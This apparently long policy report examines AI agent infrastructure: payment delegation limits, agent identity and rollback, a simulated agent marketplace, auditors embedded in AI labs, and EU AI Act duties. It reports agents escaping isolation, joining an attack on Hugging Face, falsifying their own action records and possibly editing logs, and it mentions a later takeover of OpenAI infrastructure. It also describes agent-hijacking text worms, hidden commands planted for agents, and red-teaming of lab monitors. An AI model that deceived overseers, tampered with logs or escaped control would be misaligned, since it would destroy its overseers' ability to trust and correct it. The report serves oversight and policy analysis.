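| What happens | Limit that applies | Who checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
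| The travel company's agent passes on €300 | The traveller's €500, purpose and deadline | The airline's agent, then the payment service | Valid |
| The airline's agent tries to charge €340 | €300 for the flight | The payment service | Refused |
| The travel company's agent tries to commit €250 to a hotel | The €200 that remains | The payment service | Refused |
| The traveller revokes the authority; the airline's agent then tries to charge €280 | Whether the authority is still in force | The payment service, using the current revocation record | Refused |

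The hotel can't enforce the €500 limit because it doesn't know what the flight cost. Prakash's rule isn't enough either because it compares each grant only with the one above it. The travel company's agent could give €300 to the airline's agent and another €300 to the hotel's. Both grants would pass because each is below €500, but together they come to €600.

Someone therefore has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves money against both the single-payment limit and the overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. In this example, the payment service would set aside €300 for the flight and refuse the second request for €300, even if both requests arrived at the same moment.

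The effect of revocation depends on when it happens and how often the payment service checks for it. If the traveller revokes the authority at 3pm and the service looks up its status before every payment, the airline can't charge anything after that, and the service can release the €300 it had set aside. But a service that checks only signatures and expiry times would keep accepting the credential until 6pm on Friday. Credentials that expire after ten minutes would shorten this gap to at most ten minutes, but they would need frequent renewal. If the airline had already charged €280 at 2.50pm, the traveller would need a refund.

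The payment service has most of the power in this arrangement but little information about the trip. It can check that €280 is less than €300, but not whether the flight goes to the right city. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of several recent schemes that *Provable Authority* reviews, addresses part of this problem by tying the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. If the traveller signs for a flight to Lisbon, the airline can't use the same authorisation to sell one to London. This protects the traveller only if the details were right when they signed.

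### Tracing agents and undoing their actions

Credentials are one part of agent infrastructure, the term *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses for systems outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. The paper compares training an agent to behave well with teaching someone to drive, and agent infrastructure with the traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates that roads also need.

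An agent's equivalent of a number plate has two parts. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for its actions. An agent ID identifies a particular running copy, which matters because thousands of people may use the same model for different purposes. If one agent splits a harmful task among several others, IDs could also link their actions back to it. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and reveal it only when, for example, a court requires it.

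Without such links, victims can see what an agent did to them but can't connect it to whoever runs the agent, a problem *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes as an attribution gap. Hugging Face had this problem in July. IDs would have helped it only indirectly, because agents that get in with exposed passwords have no reason to show an ID. Identification works best where a service can turn away agents that don't provide it, as an airline could.

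Identifying agents also turns identity providers into new hubs. South and colleagues warn that a provider could track which services each agent visits, the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described in banking. If most airlines accepted only a few providers, one of them could also shut a traveller's agent out of the market by refusing to vouch for it. Credentials that the traveller holds and presents directly would reduce both risks, but fewer websites can handle them.

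An ID shows who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is safe. Certificates could describe its safeguards, but a careless certifier can make matters worse. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate.

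After something goes wrong, the affected parties may want a rollback, which cancels or reverses an agent's action. Banks already do this for fraudulent payments. Two companies could agree in advance to reverse a sale if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Rolling back the purchase of the €280 ticket means returning the money and releasing the seat, which is easy a week before the flight but can't be done once the plane has left.

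Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. If the airline bears the cost of every cancelled booking, the travel company has less reason to supervise its agent. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums or deductibles that make the user pay part of the cost. That seems sensible, but insurers would need records of how often each agent makes mistakes, which are scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

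### What agents do with their permission

An agent can stay within every limit and still make a poor choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied such choices in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented customers who wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, and service agents represented restaurants. A second version replaced the restaurants with building contractors. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times with invented data.

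Each purchase's score was its value to the customer minus the price. The value was twice the average price of the items, or zero if the business failed to meet even one of the customer's requirements. For example, if a customer's dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40. An agent that paid $18 for that meal gained the customer $22, but if it paid $18 at a restaurant without the live music the customer required, the customer lost $18. The total benefit to customers was the sum of these scores.

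When the system gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a more realistic search, in which agents wrote their own queries and browsed lists of results, the leading commercial models did worse but still beat a strategy of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring amenities.

In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

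These numbers probably don't describe the best current agents, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Microsoft also ran the agents on both sides, so the experiment can't show how rival companies would design theirs to win. But rivalry could easily make the first-offer problem worse, because a company that knows about it has a reason to answer quickly and improve its offer later.

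In the Lisbon example, the travel company's agent might accept a €295 fare that arrives first and ignore a €180 fare that arrives a second later. The traveller would pay €115 more than necessary, even though every credential check passes. Credential checks also don't detect deceptive content. Some restaurants in the simulation advertised invented awards, or hid commands to the customers' agents in their descriptions. An agent has to read descriptions to do its job, so its permissions cover the deceptive ones too.

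*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends delegating a task only if someone can verify the result, and splitting up tasks that are too vague to verify. When an agent books a trip, the traveller's software can check a flight's date, price and refund terms, and it could require the agent to collect at least three offers before choosing. It can't check whether a hotel is charming, so it should show the traveller a shortlist. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that detects when an agent needs help with a way for someone to step in. This layer slows the agent down, so it makes sense for buying a non-refundable ticket but not for every fare search.

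### Shared faults and sealed markets

The common protocols that let agents exchange bookings also let faults spread between them. Chan and colleagues discuss worms made of text or images that hijack an agent and make it pass them on to other agents. A worm hidden in the airline's reply could reach the travel company's agent, then every hotel and car-hire agent it contacts, even if every agent has a valid credential and every message follows the protocol.

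One defence is to give agents a channel separate from the website that people use. The airline could then close the agents' channel during an outbreak and keep selling tickets to people. This is containment at the level of a whole service, and it works only if most agents use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents with simpler pages and higher request limits. They also think building the channel may be urgent, because agents that learn to use ordinary websites well will have less need of it.

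Even without a worm, a flaw in the protocol's software can affect many companies at once. If all 20 companies in the earlier example use the same program to check credentials, an error in it exposes all of them. The 190 separate integrations would probably contain more errors in total, but each error would affect only two companies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly argues that relying on too few kinds of agents makes their failures more likely to coincide. Having several teams independently write software for the same message format would preserve most of the convenience and reduce the shared risk.

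In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the same problem for whole markets. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another. They ask how permeable this economy should be, meaning how much it and the human economy should be able to affect each other. They also distinguish markets that people design from those that emerge as companies adopt agents. They expect the current path to lead to a vast, permeable economy that nobody planned.

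The main warning comes from finance, where trading programs react in fractions of a second, too fast for any person to intervene. Researchers think that interactions between these programs caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. Agents that negotiate millions of purchases could similarly disrupt the prices of rooms, deliveries or computing power. A market sealed off from the outside world would contain the damage, but it would be useless because its agents couldn't book a real flight.

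Tomašev and colleagues therefore look for partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. The assistant that gives way receives agent currency, which it can spend on something its user values more. If each user could convert only €500 a month, a collapse in the agent currency would cost each of them at most what they had converted.

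But a separate currency doesn't stop agents from using up things people need. If faulty agents reserve every hotel room in Lisbon with their own currency, a family trying to book by telephone can't find a room. Limits on how many rooms agents can hold, or for how long, would address that more directly. A separate currency also wouldn't make the agents equally capable. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that stronger assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest giving every user the same starting budget of agent currency, but acknowledge that stronger agents may still bid more effectively.

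No single company can set the boundary. A hotel that refuses agents loses bookings to hotels that accept them, so each hotel has a reason to accept them even if all would prefer a slower market. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem, which gives governments a role in sectors where failures would do serious harm. They suggest that regulators might require agents in high-risk sectors to pass tests in a sealed market first. That seems more practical than sealing a market already in use, though a test market can't reproduce every strategy real competitors will try.

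### What NIST and Singapore ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun with identity and permission. Its draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 February, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project would use commercially available technology and lead to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February and also asked for advice on agent security, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

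NIST favours adapting OAuth and OpenID Connect over inventing new standards, according to Plushcap's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST wants each agent to have only the access its task requires, with records that others can audit and protection against hidden commands. It also recognises that passing authority through several agents is difficult, which Prakash considers OAuth's weakest point. Before a November talk on NIST's next steps, Galluzzo (2026) noted in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. Companies that want to connect their agents now have to choose a design before the guide exists.

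Singapore's guidance focuses more on the organisation that uses the agent. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four tasks: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, set up technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. For the Lisbon trip, the travel company might cap what its agent can spend, name a manager who is accountable for it, test it and keep logs, and show travellers how to revoke its authority.

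The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought. A travel company in Singapore therefore couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier. Its position is harder if the airline's agent is at fault, because that agent may run in another country and A2A doesn't reveal its internal workings. It would help if the two companies agreed before the first booking on which records each will keep, who can see them and who refunds the traveller.

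## Outside assessors working inside AI laboratories

An airline that deals with another company's agent sees only what the agent sends it. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, because OpenAI held the records that could have warned it of the intrusion. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that outside evaluators could not have caught this by testing finished models, which was their usual method until recently. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many also depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

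In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. The arrangements that followed were quite different.

### What the two companies agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

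| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who works inside | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training checkpoints, test results and monitoring records, which differ by assessor |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic provides equipment, workspace and free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
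| Who can redact, delay or veto a report | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Can they stop training or a release? | No | No, though Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |

Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

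OpenAI's assessors have different tasks, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

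Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

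Critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

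The Hugging Face incident suggests the critics are right to care about messages and informal conversations. An assessor who could read messages from both OpenAI's security responders and its leaders might have noticed that only the responders knew about the agents' message board. An assessor limited to selected records and approved staff could easily miss this.

### The review of the Hugging Face incident

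OpenAI had already admitted outsiders once, to study that incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August and spoke to nine of its researchers.

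OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last question. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the reviewers kept the right to describe their scope and terms. They reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. It did limit them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100.

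The review found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. These looked like small experiments, but the reviewers couldn't rule out better-hidden falsifications. Assessors who rely on logs of an agent's actions now have to consider whether the agent tampered with them.

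Outside pressure also improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, which helped convince them that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Without that check, they would have missed anything OpenAI's selection missed, a problem also faced by overseers who all rely on the same report.

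The assessors also depended on AI agents for much of the analysis, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check.

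The review established much less about OpenAI's conduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. The reviewers therefore couldn't judge whether staff should have stopped testing on 27 June, even though that day fell within the agreed dates. Most of what is publicly known about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which the reviewers did not see before publication and had no mandate to verify.

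METR had asked for a broader review than this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The reviewers couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down, including for its own researchers, and the review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They still called the exercise an excellent precedent, which seems fair for the questions they could ask. A fuller inquiry would need to treat the company's decisions as part of the incident.

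### What the assessors have published

METR has produced most of the published work so far by outside assessors working inside AI laboratories. One of its staff members spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR published the results in March. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found new, specific vulnerabilities for the companies to fix.

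The largest test of Anthropic's arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, with staffing equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. This is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face review.

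METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public can't check most of these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

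The absence of a veto is therefore a limited guarantee. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state that Anthropic had made important redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing but still have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

Access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no one could have identified from the public version alone. The public version described a marked speed-up from AI that had not reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The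 public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

OpenAI's new programme has had less time. Transluce's access was due to start in early December, and Apollo plans two reports from its four months. OpenAI may also ask for time to fix problems before publication, as its September principles for assessors provide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but an open-ended one would work like a veto. Software security researchers often set a fixed deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish.

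### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. US law requires national banks to open their affairs to federal examiners, who can question officers under oath. The examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. National banks fund this regulator through fees, which they can't withhold if they dislike a report.

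METR works at Anthropic under an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give METR a regulator's powers. If METR found that a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic and, within the limits on confidential information, the public. A bank examiner who found a comparable danger could go to an agency with the power to act.

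METR has an advantage over US bank examiners because it can publish an unfavourable conclusion while the company is still deciding what to do, which gives customers, journalists and lawmakers a chance to respond. US bank regulators generally keep examiners' findings confidential, partly because news of a weakness could cause a run on the bank.

Legal power also doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator with resident examiners could make the same mistake, but it would at least have a duty to act that others could hold it to. METR has neither that duty nor the means to carry it out.

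Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee authority to delay model releases. An assessor's warning can therefore reach people who can delay a release, though they belong to the organisation under review.

### Consent, leaks and the shortage of assessors

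Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

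METR's record partly answers the concern that outside assessors will hesitate to criticise companies they depend on for access or money. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year. METR also doesn't rely on fees from the companies it assesses, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months.

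But a company's power to withdraw consent can influence an assessor without any threat. In the Hugging Face review, Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. The worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure is the best evidence for Gyges's objection. Disclosing the influence helps readers allow for it, but only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove it.

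The shortage of qualified people makes dependence worse. A company that fell out with METR would have few replacements, and a government that wanted to require audits would have few assessors to choose from. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a certain kind of failure, they will probably miss it at both companies. OpenAI has chosen several assessors, which offers some protection if they don't all depend on the same OpenAI tests. Access is also of limited use without skill. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

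Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, especially when one assessor works for two rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI's terms for Transluce reduce the risk of leaks by requiring approval of each staff member and the use of supplied devices on site. These controls seem more justified than a ban on reading internal messages, because they restrict what information assessors can take away while leaving them free to investigate on site. Staff approval could become a way to exclude critics, so it helps that the agreement lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the grounds for screening.

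### Levels of audit assurance

The word "embedded" is used for both a six-week pilot and months of near-employee access, so readers can infer little from it about how far to trust a report. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The scale runs from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

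A higher level means stronger evidence, whatever the verdict. An auditor who spends a week with documents chosen by the company may find no problems because the company left out the documents that would reveal them. The Hugging Face review belongs near the bottom of such a scale, since it was short and covered a fixed list of questions using data that OpenAI supplied. METR's work at Anthropic probably belongs higher, because it lasted longer and drew on broader access, but it can't reach the top while it depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

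A more modest proposal is to standardise what assessors disclose about their working conditions. Transluce plans to document its terms using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If every assessor did this, readers could compare arrangements without agreeing on a grade.

AVERI's top level is designed to account for a dishonest company, but the Hugging Face review also had to consider dishonest agents. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The reviewers thought such tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. An assessor would be better protected by a second copy of the logs, made as the agents work and stored where neither the agents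 nor the staff running the test can change it.

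## The EU AI Act's division of duties among developers, deployers and regulators

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives regulators powers that don't depend on a company's consent, whereas METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. The Act also sets out the duties that organisations in an AI supply chain have to one another. Without it, they would settle these duties by contract, often on the larger company's terms.

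*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) described the underlying problem while the Act was still a draft. A company can't see into its own supply chain beyond a certain point, which the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The hospital, for example, can't see how the developer tested the model. When a chain crosses borders, companies may also be able to place parts of it where the law is weakest. The Act tries to deal with both problems, but many of the rules that would help a hospital don't apply yet.

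### Duties and dates

The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, as well as separate information for companies that build on the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Nemko's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents,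 and securing both the model and the machines that hold it.

Other rules depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or emergency triage, and can also be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

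In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules days before most of them would have taken effect. The legislators said they did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Duties | Who has them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary (Article 53); managing systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
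| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the purposes in Annex III, including Articles 14, 25 and 26 | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

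Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. The Act also bans some practices, and the Omnibus added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect in December 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

### Computing thresholds

The EU uses the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its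 model is an exception.

Companies that modify someone else's model become its providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the hospital's model. The integrator then trains it further on a million hospital notes of 1,000 tokens each. If the model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is 10²⁶, about 170,000 times higher.

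The integrator therefore has none of the duties of a model provider, even if its training changed how the model treats urgent notes. This exempts small companies from rules meant for frontier developers, which seems right. But the amount of computing used for a modification doesn't reliably show how much it changes the model, since a short training run can remove a model's safeguards. That leaves the rules on high-risk systems to cover such changes, and those rules apply only when the system's purpose is high-risk.

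### The hospital, party by party

The scheduling agent in the earlier example probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even though it delayed an urgent scan by three months. Filling cancelled appointments isn't among the purposes in Annex III, and an ordinary booking system isn't a medical device. The Omnibus also clarified that software intended solely for "service efficiency" or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. The Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose, so few duties can apply to a system with a harmless purpose even when its mistakes are dangerous.

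| Party | Role under the Act | Duties now | Extra duties if the agent were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Articles 53 and 55 | Agree in writing what information and help the integrator will get |
| Cloud company | None merely for hosting | None | Probably a similar written agreement |
| Integrator | Provider of the agent | Tell patients they are dealing with AI, if the agent messages them | Manage risks, keep records, design for oversight, assess the agent before sale |
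| Hospital | Deployer | Support staff in learning about AI | Follow instructions, appoint overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs |
| Outside assessor | None by default | None | A licensed body must check some kinds of system before sale |

High-risk status would have changed what happened to the scan. Under Article 14, the integrator would have had to consider that a clerk who approves forty changes at once can't examine each of them. Under Article 26, the hospital would have needed a clerk with the time and authority to refuse changes. It would also have had to tell its staff and their representatives about the agent before introducing it (European Commission, *Article 26*).

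Two regulators would share the case. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the integrator and the hospital. If the hospital had bought the agent from the model's developer, the AI Office would normally supervise that company for both the model and the agent, and the national authority would still supervise the hospital. A national authority that suspects a problem with an agent supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to decide whether to do so.

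### Where information gets stuck

The integrator needs to know how the model behaves, and the Act entitles it to some of that information. The developer's disclosures under Article 53 must include the maximum length of text the model accepts, so the integrator couldn't claim it had to guess how much of a patient's note the model could read. But the developer doesn't have to test the model as a hospital scheduler, and the stronger duty to agree on technical access and other help applies only to high-risk systems.

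The hospital could face a worse gap if it changed how it used the agent. Suppose its emergency department starts using the agent to rank arriving patients by urgency. Emergency triage is a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes an organisation the provider of a system if it gives the system a high-risk purpose, puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The hospital would then have to document, test and assess software it didn't write.

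The integrator would stop being the provider of that system but would normally have to help the hospital. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. However, the integrator owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its agent must not become a high-risk system. One sentence in the contract could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to meet them. The exemption is fair to an integrator that never intended its agent for triage, but the hospital's lawyers should look for that sentence before the emergency department starts its experiment.

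Reports of harm have to pass from deployers back to developers. A hospital using a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident, and the provider must report it to the national authority. The Act doesn't clearly oblige the integrator to tell the model's developer as well, although the developer is expected under Article 55 to keep track of serious incidents involving its model. Since the scheduling agent isn't high-risk, even the hospital's report to the provider is optional. The developer might never learn that its model treats shortened notes as routine, and other hospitals could repeat the mistake. A contract clause requiring the hospital and the integrator to pass on such cases would take little effort and could be written before 2027.

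### Whether the rules suit AI agents

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company whose tools or services it builds in, apart from free open-source tools. The provider therefore has to know its suppliers, but common protocols let an agent find and use tools that nobody chose in advance. If a triage agent requested a vehicle from a private ambulance company's agent, it's unclear whether the ambulance company would count as a supplier. If it did, the provider would need an agreement before the first request, so it would have to limit the agent to an approved list, which is probably worth doing for triage anyway.

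Agents also change more often than most regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses how often AI systems change and notes that the AI Office is still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An integrator can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by covering likely changes in the original one. For example, it could test its agent with two models from the start and describe in the assessment how it will switch between them.

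The transition rules are a poor match for this pace of change. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This works for a scanner with a fixed design, but it gives providers of agents an incentive to release early and then avoid major improvements, including improvements to safety.

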